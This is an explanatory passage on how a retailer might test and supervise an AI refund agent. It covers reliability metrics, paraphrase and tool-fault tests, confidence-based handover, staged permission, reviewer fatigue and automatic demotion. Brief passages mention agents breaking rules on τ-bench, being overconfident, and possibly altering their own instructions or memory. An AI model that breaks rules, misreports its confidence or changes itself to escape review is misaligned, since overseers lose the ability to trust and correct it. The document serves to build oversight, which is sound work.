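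### Which of the two is easier to manage

Agent B is suitable for a limited job if the retailer can tell in advance which requests it will get wrong. If the tenth of requests it gets wrong are all gift returns, a simple rule can send those to staff, and the agent will handle everything else correctly. The refund agent's failures are also concentrated, but less so. Gift returns and missing parcels make up 10% of its requests in an ordinary month but account for 240 of its 480 failures.

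But if the requests that agent B gets wrong look just like the others, no rule can pick them out. Customers who make those requests are also worse off than with agent A, because asking again gets them the same wrong answer.

Agent A needs a different remedy. The retailer could have it decide each request twice without paying, then pay only if the two decisions match. If the two runs fail independently, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. In the worst case, where two wrong decisions always match, the retailer hands over the 18% of requests on which the decisions differ and gets 1.2% of the rest wrong. Deciding twice would not help with agent B, which makes the same mistake both times.

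Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, because its developers can investigate those tasks and its users can put safeguards around them. They are right about most refund work, where a second run costs money and doesn't explain the fault. But agent B is safe to use only if the tasks it fails on can be identified.

### Twelve measures of reliability

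Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other industries assess reliability, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve metrics for agents, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs match in outcome, types of action, order of actions and cost | Outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)² |
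| Robustness (3) | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | Success under the change ÷ normal success, capped at 1 |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, ranks successes above failures, and does both | Brier score = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)² |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are | 1 − (share of tasks with a breach × average severity) |

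Here *p* is the success rate on one task, *c* is the agent's stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Agent A scores 0.64 for outcome consistency and agent B scores 1.

The study that Rabanser and colleagues published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, up from 14 models in its first version. The researchers used the GAIA benchmark, whose questions require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and the corrected set of 26 τ-bench airline tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tested it with five paraphrases of each task, changed data formats, and tool faults injected with a probability of 0.2. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

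Accuracy rose steadily across the two years of releases, while overall reliability improved only slowly. The gap was wider on GAIA. On τ-bench, which is much closer to the refund agent's work, reliability improved moderately, in step with capability.

Repeated runs often gave different outcomes. Outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75% in the 14-model version, according to Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary in *New Paper*. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Runs varied even though the researchers set sampling temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero wherever they could. Agents running at higher temperatures may vary more.

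Recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach on τ-bench. The retailer would class many of these as serious failures, so the finding supports testing the 1% limit separately.

The severity scores are less useful to the retailer. A GPT-4o judge rated each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions placed exposure of personal data in the "high" band, between 6 and 8. But the formula treats scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium and gives them half the maximum weight. A retailer that considers leaking a customer's address a serious failure should apply its own grades.

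Rabanser and colleagues also argue that systematic testing on these metrics could have revealed the weaknesses behind the Replit, Operator and New York incidents before release. This argument has limits, because OpenAI had already measured the weakness behind the Operator incident and released the agent anyway.

### Are the scores independent of accuracy?

The researchers wanted to measure reliability separately from capability, so that an agent wouldn't score as more reliable just because it solved more tasks. Their formulas only partly separate the two.

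An agent that fails every task gets a perfect outcome consistency score of 1. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50%, it becomes far more useful, but its score falls from 0.64 to 0. The score returns to 0.64 if the chance then rises to 90%. Models that are beginning to solve hard tasks may therefore look less consistent for a while, which could explain some of the slow progress on GAIA.

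The overall predictability score is a Brier score, so it also depends on accuracy. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. It can therefore raise its predictability score by becoming more accurate, without getting any better at recognising its own mistakes.

The correlation between two runs of the same task separates the two properties better. It is 0 for an agent with the same chance of success on every task and 1 for an agent that always fails the same tasks and passes the rest, regardless of their average success rates. The retailer already needs this correlation to calculate how many independent trials its repeated runs are equivalent to.

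Consistency, predictability and robustness each make up a third of the overall score. Within consistency, outcomes count for a third, costs for another third, and the two measures of the agent's actions share the rest. Outcome consistency is therefore a ninth of the overall score. Making agent A's outcomes perfectly consistent would raise its overall score by only 0.04. Tool faults and changed formats make up another two ninths. Most models already score close to 1 on both, so that part of the score has little room to rise and flattens the trend.

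Rabanser and colleagues offer equal weights as a default and encourage users to choose their own. They leave safety out of the total because an average would hide rare but severe failures. The retailer doesn't need a total. It cares a great deal about whether the same request gets the same refund, and very little about whether the agent reads the order or the policy first.

These problems make the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability uncertain, particularly because τ-bench contributed only 26 tasks. But they don't overturn the more modest conclusion that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee consistent outcomes or useful confidence scores. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so later models have to be tested separately.

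The researchers acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They also think that autonomous agents in high-stakes work need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stops mattering. At 99.9%, the refund agent would fail ten times a month. The retailer breaks even at 95%, so it can use an agent long before accuracy reaches 99.9%, while the pattern of failures still matters.

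### Changing the words

To test how much wording matters, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. The researchers suggest this is because a misread request on τ-bench still leads to a small set of possible actions, whereas on GAIA it can start the agent on an entirely different web search.

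Gupta ran a similar test with 20 tasks in customer support, online shopping, travel and scheduling. The test used two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with two runs in each condition. The strongest rewording included paraphrases, irrelevant details and customers who corrected themselves halfway through. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, which matches 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs.

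The robustness formula gives this a seemingly good score of 0.91, even though failures nearly quadrupled, from 5 to 19. The retailer pays for failures, so it should compare failure rates as well as success rates.

Gupta also claims that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%, and advises companies to expect 70% to 80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. The results don't support a correction that large. Even with rewording and tool faults together, Gemini's score fell only to 84.0%. The study shows that wording matters, but 20 tasks and two models are too few to establish a general correction for benchmark scores.

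A rewording test can also make an agent look fragile when it isn't, because a paraphrase may change the meaning. In one example that Rabanser and colleagues give, a customer with "3 checked bags" becomes one with "a few bags with me---three total", which could just as well mean cabin bags. That example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for their main results. Someone who knows the returns policy should check the retailer's paraphrases before they are used to test the agent.

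Ordinary inconsistency can also look like sensitivity to wording. Agent A's outcome changes between two identical runs 18% of the time. If its outcome also changes in 18% of paraphrased pairs, the new wording has made no difference. The tester therefore has to rerun the original wording too and compare the two rates.

### How often customers use each wording

Even a sound paraphrase test doesn't give the failure rate in use, because that rate depends on how often customers use each wording. Wordings within one kind of request therefore need to be weighted, just as the kinds of request do. The refund agent fails on 2% of clothes returns, and this average might break down as follows.

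| How the customer writes | Share of clothes returns | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain full sentences | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Short fragments | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Long story with the request buried inside | 10% | 8% | 0.8% |
| All clothes returns | 100% | | 2.0% |

*Illustrative figures for the invented refund agent.*

A test with equal numbers of each wording would give 3.7%, while one with only plain sentences would give 1% and miss the worst group.

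Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not based on an operational profile. They argue that general agents can receive almost any instruction, so there is no fixed mix of instructions to measure against. A refund agent has a much narrower job, and the retailer can sample its own log to see how customers write. The retailer should draw the acceptance test from those messages and use invented paraphrases to look for faults.

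### Changing the tools

The agent's customers change, and so do its tools. After a software update, an order date of 2026-03-04 might reach the agent as 04/03/2026. If the agent reads this as April 3, it will think the customer has an extra month to return the shoes. Rabanser and colleagues tested models with changes like this, including new date formats and renamed fields, and most handled them well. They caution that these changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use.

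Most models also did well when tools failed, but the published procedure makes this less impressive. Software around the tool injects a fault into 20% of calls, then retries up to three times by itself, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls

If a task takes ten calls, about 19% of runs would include a visible fault, compared with 89% without the automatic retries. The high scores therefore reflect the retries as well as the agents.

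In Gupta's test, the agent saw the error and had to deal with it. A simple design that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one that also reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simpler designs cope better under stress, but a difference this size could easily be chance. Gupta also finds that rate limits, where a service rejects requests that arrive too fast, do more harm than timeouts. Agents failed 5 of 80 runs with rate limits and 1 of 80 with timeouts, which could easily be chance too.

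In both tests, a call that times out never runs. The timeout that should worry the retailer most is one where the payment service has sent the money but lost the reply, which can happen in real use. An agent that tries again then pays the customer twice. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list runaway retries and late escalation among the ways an agent's loop can fail even when each output looks plausible. The retailer should make the test shop carry out a payment, hide the reply, and see whether the agent checks the order before it pays again.

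### Using confidence to hand over cases

An agent that could tell when it was about to fail could hand over those requests and keep the rest. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behaviour when the agent detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. The retailer can turn the idea into a rule. At $5 saved per settled request and $80 lost per failure, settling a request with a true chance of success *c* pays when

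80 × (1 − *c*) < 5

or when *c* is above 93.75%. This assumes that staff get the handed-over requests right.

The rule works only if the agent's stated confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, requests with 95% stated confidence succeed 95% of the time. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests in a month, hands none of them over, and has this record.

| Stated confidence | Requests | Actual success | Failures | Gain if the agent settles them |
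|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6,000 | 99% | 60 | $25,200 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 90% | 200 | −$6,000 |
| 90% | 1,200 | 80% | 240 | −$13,200 |
| 70% | 800 | 65% | 280 | −$18,400 |
| All requests | 10,000 | 92.2% | 780 | −$12,400 |

*Illustrative figures for the invented refund agent.*

If the agent settles everything, the retailer loses $12,400. If the retailer trusts the stated figures and lets the agent settle only the first two groups, it gains $19,200. The second group still loses money, because the agent's true success rate there is 90%, not the stated 95%. Handing over that group too would raise the gain to $25,200, so the agent's overconfidence costs the retailer $6,000 a month.

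A summary score can easily hide this. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by averaging the difference between stated and actual success across groups, weighted by group size, and subtracting the result from 1. This agent scores 97.4%, but its five-point error close to the threshold costs the retailer money. An error of the same size in the 70% group costs nothing, because the retailer hands over those requests either way.

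Handing over the second group would also mean handing over 40% of requests, twice the limit in the retailer's claim. The retailer could keep the limit and give up $6,000 a month, or raise it if it has enough staff. If it raises the limit, it has to rewrite the claim before the acceptance test begins.

Besides calibration, an agent needs discrimination, which means giving its successes higher confidence than its failures. An agent that succeeds on 90% of requests and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to decide which requests to hand over. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 50% is no better than guessing. The agent in the table scores about 84%, counting ties as half. If its confidence were no better than guessing, handing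 over 2,000 requests would remove only about 156 of the 780 failures, and the retailer would lose $9,920.

Most models were in roughly this situation on τ-bench. All the models were badly overconfident, and for most of them, setting aside the least confident answers improved accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did modestly better. Calibration has improved in newer models and was noticeably better on GAIA, but the ability to pick out individual failures on GAIA has mostly stagnated or got worse. Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. If the refund agent had that fault, it would send staff requests that it could have settled itself.

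The retailer can correct poor calibration without changing the model. If requests marked 95% succeed 90% of the time in tests, it can read 95% as 90%. Corrections like this can't fix poor discrimination, because they leave the requests ranked in the same order.

It also matters when the agent is asked for its confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked after the agent had finished the task, when the refund agent would already have sent the money. The retailer needs the agent to work out the refund, state its confidence, and only then pay or hand over the case. Results from asking afterwards may not apply to asking before payment, because the agent doesn't yet know whether the payment will go through or how the customer will reply.

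People who use leading models through standard interfaces can run an agent twice and compare its decisions, so the researchers overstate the case when they defend self-assessment as the only method available to these users. The kind of request is another signal that doesn't depend on self-assessment. For the refund agent, the fact that a request is a gift return is a better reason to hand it over than a confidence score of 85% from a model that is usually overconfident.

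Whichever signals the retailer uses, it has to check the cases the agent keeps. To show with 95% confidence that requests marked 95% likely to succeed do so more than 93.75% of the time, the retailer needs 47 successes in a row on such requests, or a longer test if it allows some failures. It should choose the threshold on practice requests, then run the acceptance test on new ones with that threshold in place, because the rule for handing over is part of the configuration.

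## Granting, widening and withdrawing permission on the evidence

Suppose the vendor reduces the refund agent's handover rate, and the new version, 1.4, takes a fresh acceptance test. It handles 299 requests with seven ordinary failures and no serious ones, so the upper bounds on both failure rates are below the retailer's limits. (These figures, like the retailer's others, are illustrative.) The retailer still has to decide what the agent may do.

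*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. The retailer could therefore accept the result and still have a person approve every refund. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) requires not only evidence before deployment, but also that law, contracts and company policy permit the work and that somebody accountable accept the remaining risk. For the retailer, that person is the finance manager, who will want to know the risk in dollars.

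### Choosing a refund limit

At 10,000 requests a month, a serious failure rate of 1% means 100 serious failures. If none of them costs more than the refund limit, the expected loss at the upper bound is at most

10,000 × 1% × $200 = $20,000 a month

With a $50 limit, it is at most $5,000.

A $50 limit also leaves the agent with fewer requests to settle. If 40% of requests are for $50 or less, only about 120 of the 299 test requests would have been that small. With 120 clean trials, the upper bound rises from 1% to 2.5%, so the loss figure is still 4,000 × 2.5% × $50, or $5,000, rather than the $2,000 that a 1% bound would give.

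The retailer gains about $8,500 a month with the $50 limit, compared with about $21,000 with the $200 limit. Both figures assume that the agent fails in 2.3% of transactions, as it did in the test, and that failures still cost $80 on average. A low limit therefore makes more sense for a month or two, to gather evidence, than permanently. During that time, the 20% ceiling on handovers can apply only to the small refunds.

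The manager could also start from the loss she will accept and work out how much testing each limit requires.

| Refund limit | Highest acceptable rate of serious failures | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1% | 299 |
| $100 | 0.5% | 598 |
| $200 | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| $500 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

*Trials needed to keep the expected loss at the upper bound to $5,000 a month. Illustrative figures for the invented refund agent.*

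These are expected losses, and a single fault could lose much more money in a day. If a bad update made the agent pay the wrong person every time, 333 requests at $200 each would cost $66,600 before anyone looked at the monthly figures. A daily cap on total payments limits that loss.

### Five stages of release

The retailer can widen the agent's permission in stages, each of which produces evidence with its own bias.

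| Stage | What the agent does | What the retailer learns | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Decides on live requests, but software only records its decisions | How its decisions compare with those of staff | Staff make mistakes too, and their questions help the agent |
| Approval of each action | Proposes an action for a person to approve or correct | How often people correct it | Reviewers remove errors, and may stop looking |
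| Limited share of traffic | Settles a random 5% of requests alone | How often it fails unaided | Some failures come to light late or never |
| Low limits | Settles all requests up to $50 | How often it fails at full volume | No evidence about larger refunds |
| Wider limits | Settles all requests up to $200 | How often it fails on larger refunds | No evidence about requests it hands over |

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose a similar sequence for medicine in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*. Their system first observes and flags problems, next makes recommendations that people review, and only then takes limited action itself.

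Shadow mode puts no customer at risk, and it can include requests that the agent has no permission to settle. But agreement with staff is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because staff also make mistakes. Suppose staff get 2% of decisions wrong and the agent gets 3% wrong, but never on the same request. They will disagree on about 5% of requests, and the staff member will be wrong in two fifths of those disagreements. Somebody has to judge the disagreements without knowing who made which decision. They should also check a sample of the agreements, because in practice the agent and the staff may misread the same clause.

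The agent can also benefit from the staff member's work. If an experienced employee asks whether the customer has worn the shoes, an agent that reads the reply gets the crucial fact without asking for it. The retailer should record what the agent would have done at each point before the agent sees the next message from staff.

### Why approved actions look too good

When a person approves each action, the results show how well the agent and the reviewer do together. Suppose the agent gets 5% of its proposals wrong. At first the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, but after months of clicking "approve" catches only 20%.

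| | Attentive reviewers | Tired reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that reviewers correct | 4% | 1% |
| Wrong outcomes for customers | 1% | 4% |
| Agent's own failure rate | 5% | 5% |

*Illustrative figures for the invented refund agent.*

The agent alone would get the right outcome for 95% of customers, and attentive reviewers raise that to 99%. When the reviewers get tired, the correction rate falls by three quarters, and the share of customers getting the wrong outcome rises from 1% to 4%. The agent appears to have improved because fewer of its decisions are being corrected.

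*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) recommends periodic checks with planted errors. If the retailer slips 50 wrong proposals into the queue, blocks their payment, and finds that reviewers caught ten, the catch rate is about 20%. Dividing the 1% correction rate by 20% gives a true failure rate of about 5%.

Reviewers may also need training. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* raises the idea of certifying clinicians to use a specific AI tool, on the grounds that they need to know how it fails and when to override it. The retailer could start by showing its reviewers the failures from the acceptance test.

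After this stage, the agent handles a small random share of requests alone, which gives the first direct evidence of how it does with real customers. At 5%, it settles 500 requests a month. The share has to be random because overnight requests alone, for example, may be an unusual mix. Auditors also have to check the outcomes instead of waiting for complaints.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah began a higher-stakes staged release, a pilot in which Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled substances or changing a treatment plan.

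Accounts of the stages in Utah's prescription renewal pilot differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* and Healthesystems describe a doctor reviewing each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes out, then a retrospective review for the next 1,000 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead reports that the AI handles a class of medication alone after the first 250 prescriptions in that class.

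If doctors found no serious errors in 250 cases, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would be about 1.2%. This bound would apply to each drug class separately if they reviewed 250 prescriptions per class, but only to the overall mix if they reviewed 250 patients in total. In that case, the average drug would have had little more than one patient.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to doctors, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. If the first reviewer was right in each case, the AI handled about 85% of all cases appropriately.

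When a reviewer didn't approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor thought so raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. If no second doctor reviews the renewals that the first reviewer approved, this procedure can raise the figure but can't lower it. A fairer procedure would also send a random sample of approved renewals to a second doctor.

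The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. They judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom its questions didn't cover.

That gap is close to what concerns Utah's Medical Licensing Board. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient and look for side effects. The state replied that a doctor still reviews every recommendation. Those reviews are a good reason to think patients are safe for now, but they don't show that the AI would be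 safe once they stop.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The tuned system would be a new configuration that renews prescriptions the tested version sent to a doctor. The 91% figure doesn't cover those renewals.

### A record covers only what the agent was allowed to do

The retailer could make the same mistake with its refund limit. Suppose the agent settles 8,000 refunds of up to $50 over two months, and auditors find almost nothing wrong. This record can't by itself justify a higher limit, such as $150, because it contains no refunds above $50, and larger refunds may more often involve several items, payment by instalments or a fraudster.

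The agent's record on smaller refunds still shows that it can identify customers, understand their messages and operate the payment service, all of which larger refunds also require. To learn about the rest, the retailer can keep the agent in shadow mode on requests between $50 and $200 while letting it settle the smaller ones. If reviewers check 299 of these larger requests and find no serious failures, the upper bound on the serious failure rate for that range is 1%. At 10.8 minutes per case, the time that Vaghasiya and colleagues' reviewers took, this is about 54 hours of work.

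Handovers create a similar gap. Suppose the agent settles 80% of requests, fails on 2% of those, and hands over the rest. A manager who sees the 2% tells it to hand over only half as many. If it fails on 30% of the extra requests it now handles, failures rise from 1.6% of all requests to 4.6%.

### Privileges for doctors and licences for AI

Hospitals make similar decisions about surgeons. They check a surgeon's credentials, such as her licence and training, and separately grant her privileges to perform particular procedures. She might be allowed to remove gallbladders but not to transplant livers. Likewise, the retailer can accept a vendor's documents but let the agent settle only clothes returns.

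Medical educators apply this idea through "entrustable professional activities", units of work that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee is competent at them. Wade (2024), in *Does a service provide safe, effective rehabilitation?*, quotes the educator ten Cate, who distinguishes these activities, which describe work, from competencies, which describe physicians. A trainee may progress from watching to working under direct supervision, then with a supervisor on call, and eventually to supervising others.

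The system depends on supervisors' judgement, which can be a poor guide to performance. In *Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers*, Harrison, Nobleza and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 28 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, then filmed them handling simulated emergencies. Physicians' ratings correlated with performance at 0.57. Ratings from supervisors in the participants' own professions, available for only 17 participants, correlated at −0.02.

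Even the 0.57 may be too high, because the people who scored the films had also given the ratings. The physicians' ratings correlated more strongly with months of experience, at 0.85. A manager could similarly come to trust a refund agent because it has been running for a year, so the retailer should rely on audited failures instead of impressions.

Several proposals extend these ideas to AI. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* recommends deciding task by task whether to use a tool, since one that is good at offering alternative explanations may be unfit to decide whether a student progresses. *AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal by Gin and colleagues to assess AI tools for ability, integrity and benevolence, as supervisors assess trainees.

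Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, ask whether it is time to license AI that practises medicine. Under their scheme, according to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, boards could place an AI system on probation, require changes to it, or suspend or revoke its licence. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would combine three classes of licence with four levels of autonomy. It would guarantee a final decision within 90 days of a complete application and require a two-thirds vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. The deadline would help developers plan, but testing can fail to settle whether a system is competent within 90 days. The two-thirds requirement would also make it harder to narrow permission for a whole class of systems when new evidence is unfavourable.

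Agents differ from doctors in ways that limit the comparison. Under Wade's method for judging rehabilitation services, a few demonstrated competencies count as evidence of the rest. This is reasonable for people whose skills developed together, but risky for agents, whose abilities are more uneven. A vendor can also replace an agent's model overnight, whereas a surgeon changes little from week to week. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, describes a related danger she calls "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after a customer has accepted the tool, and those changes get less scrutiny than the tool did at the start.

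Accountability is harder to replace. Nica and colleagues point out that a language model can't answer for the consequences of a clinical decision. An employee who has permission to make a payment may still hold back because it looks wrong or because she could lose her job over it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that organisations depend on this restraint and can't assume that agents will show it. Assessing an agent's "integrity" therefore means counting how often it breaks rules. Agents are easier to test than surgeons, though, because a tester can give them hundreds of cases in a night without risk to anyone.

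### Promotion and demotion in the Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja's framework, the Digital Apprentice, writes the rules for changing an agent's permission into software. It tracks each skill separately. An agent begins by watching people work and produces nothing. It then writes drafts in isolation, proposes actions for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Moving from watching to drafting requires only a person's authorisation. For each later promotion, all these conditions must hold:

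- reviewers corrected a smaller share of the latest batch of outputs than of the batch three earlier;
- the latest correction rate is below a set limit;
- enough outputs reach a minimum quality score, if a validated scorer exists;
- a person has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

Suppose reviewers correct 18, 12, 8 and 4 of the refund agent's proposals in four batches of 200, so the correction rate falls from 9% to 2%. If the limit for promotion is 3%, the retailer should compare it with the upper confidence bound on the latest rate, as in an acceptance test. That bound is about 4.5%, so the agent does not yet qualify. Promotion also depends on the quality score and authorisation.

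The requirement to improve also means that an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never be promoted, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. The retailer could drop the requirement without losing any protection, as long as it keeps a strict limit on the correction rate.

An agent is demoted automatically if its correction rate gets too high or the requests become too unlike those it has seen. It makes sense to require a person to approve promotion but not demotion, because an unnecessary demotion wastes some staff time while a late one harms customers. But once the agent acts alone, people step in only for exceptions, so the correction rate may stay low even if the agent gets worse. The rule then depends on somebody checking a random sample of the agent's work.

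Weber and Taneja used one language model to score another's answers to 40 to 60 prompts in each part of their pilot. Setting up the system with an expert's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. A new topic lowered it to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals, describe the pilot as an illustration of the mechanism, and didn't test whether promoted agents do better.

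### Valid evidence that no longer applies

The Digital Apprentice demotes an agent mainly after its work gets worse. Shajari's approach, ACCA, can narrow an agent's permission before anything goes wrong. It distinguishes whether evidence is still valid from whether it applies to present conditions. The retailer's October test report could still be valid in January because it is accurate, properly signed and unexpired, but it wouldn't apply to January's gift returns if the test included no gift returns.

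Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. When a severe disruption begins, that evidence no longer applies, even though the agent hasn't changed. ACCA might then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person's approval or allow it only to make recommendations. New or restored evidence can widen the agent's permission again, but never beyond a ceiling that the owner has set.

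ACCA also deals with actions that are waiting when permission changes. Each change in what the agent may do gets a new number. If the agent queues an order under number 41 and its trading limit then drops under number 42, the software that carries out orders rejects the queued order, which then needs fresh authorisation. Likewise, if the retailer cuts the refund limit to $50 at noon, a $150 refund that the agent queued at 11:55 should not go through.

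Shajari tested ACCA with scenarios in one domain, trading with a simulated broker. The tests checked that the software narrowed and restored permission and rejected outdated actions when it should. They don't show that it would work in other domains or prevent harm. ACCA also requires someone to list in advance the conditions each piece of evidence depends on. If the retailer never recorded that its test assumed few gift returns, ACCA wouldn't respond to a rise in gift returns.

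### What each change affects

Cuneo and colleagues count an earlier result only where its conditions still hold, and they choose new tests to fit what has changed instead of repeating every test. For the refund agent, this could work as follows.

| Change | What the retailer must check again | What usually carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Both failure rates, the handover rate and any confidence threshold | The operational profile and the payment software's limits |
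| Instructions or returns policy | Affected answer keys and both failure rates | Answer keys for unaffected requests |
| Payment tool | Transactions that end in a payment, especially false reports of one | Results for refusals |
| Mix of requests | The overall failure rates | The failure rate for each kind of request |
| Grader | Every measured rate | The recorded runs, which the new grader can mark again |
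| Higher refund limit | Refunds above the old limit | Results for refunds below it |

*Illustrative entries for the invented refund agent.*

Weber and Taneja distinguish three possible causes of a rise in the measured failure rate: the agent has got worse, the expert has changed methods, or the scoring rules have shifted. The retailer can't tell from the rate alone which of these happened, but it can check for a change in scoring by marking some old runs again.

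A new model voids the most evidence, but comparing it with the old version can save some grading. Suppose the retailer runs versions 1.4 and 1.5 on 299 new requests and they produce the same outcome every time. The retailer can then be 95% confident that their outcomes differ on fewer than 1% of requests. Version 1.4's serious failure rate is also below 1%, so version 1.5's should be below 2%, but with only 90% confidence because both bounds have to hold. This isn't enough for the retailer's claim, but it requires no grading of the new runs. The retailer could start version 1.5 with a $25 limit while reviewers grade them. At a 2% failure rate, that limit keeps the expected loss to $5,000 a month.

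The retailer should also keep a record of versions that fail. A version at the 1% limit has up to a 5% chance of passing, so if a vendor submits five such versions, there is about a 23% chance that at least one passes.

A vendor might update the model without announcing it, or the agent might alter its own instructions or memory as it works. Under Shajari's approach, a changed agent doesn't automatically keep its old permission just because it has the same name and login. The retailer can look for such changes by running the same 50 test requests every night, which would cost about $900 a month at the $0.61 per run that Yao and colleagues paid. Outcomes vary between runs even when the agent hasn't changed, so the retailer needs several nights' results from the accepted version for comparison.

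### Monitoring between assessments

Nightly tests won't detect a change in the customers, so the retailer can also audit 100 randomly chosen transactions a week and automatically cut the agent's permission if six or more have failed. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% would trigger this rule by chance in about 1.5% of weeks, or less than once a year. If the rate jumped to 10%, the rule would have a 94% chance of detecting it in the first full week. If it rose to only 5%, the chance would be 38% each week.

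Serious failures are too rare for a sample this small to catch reliably. A program can instead compare every payment with its order and report any that went to the wrong card or exceeded the price. It won't detect a fraudulent claim, but checking all 10,000 transactions this way takes little effort.

### The cost of reassessment and of stale permission

Suppose a full acceptance test costs $5,000, mostly for writing requests and checking grades. If an update raised the failure rate to 7%, the agent would lose the retailer $16,000 a month. If nobody noticed until the claim expired after six months, the loss would be $96,000. On cost alone, the test would be worthwhile if the update had more than about a 5% chance of raising the failure rate that much. If weekly audits caught the problem after a month, the chance would have to be above 31%. If they caught it after a week, the loss would be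 only about $3,700, less than the cost of the test.

Good monitoring can therefore replace some full assessments when failures are minor and easy to reverse. It's a poor substitute when failures are serious, because an audit finds them only after they have affected customers. The retailer should test a new model before release even if the calculation supports waiting.

Testing too often is expensive as well. If the vendor changed the model every week and the retailer tested each version, the tests would cost about $21,700 a month, slightly more than the retailer gains from the agent. Switching the agent off for ten days during each test would cost another $7,000. The retailer could ask the vendor to combine its updates into one release every few months and keep the old version running until the new one passes. An urgent security fix can't wait, so the retailer could install it at once and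 lower the refund limit until it has tested the new version.
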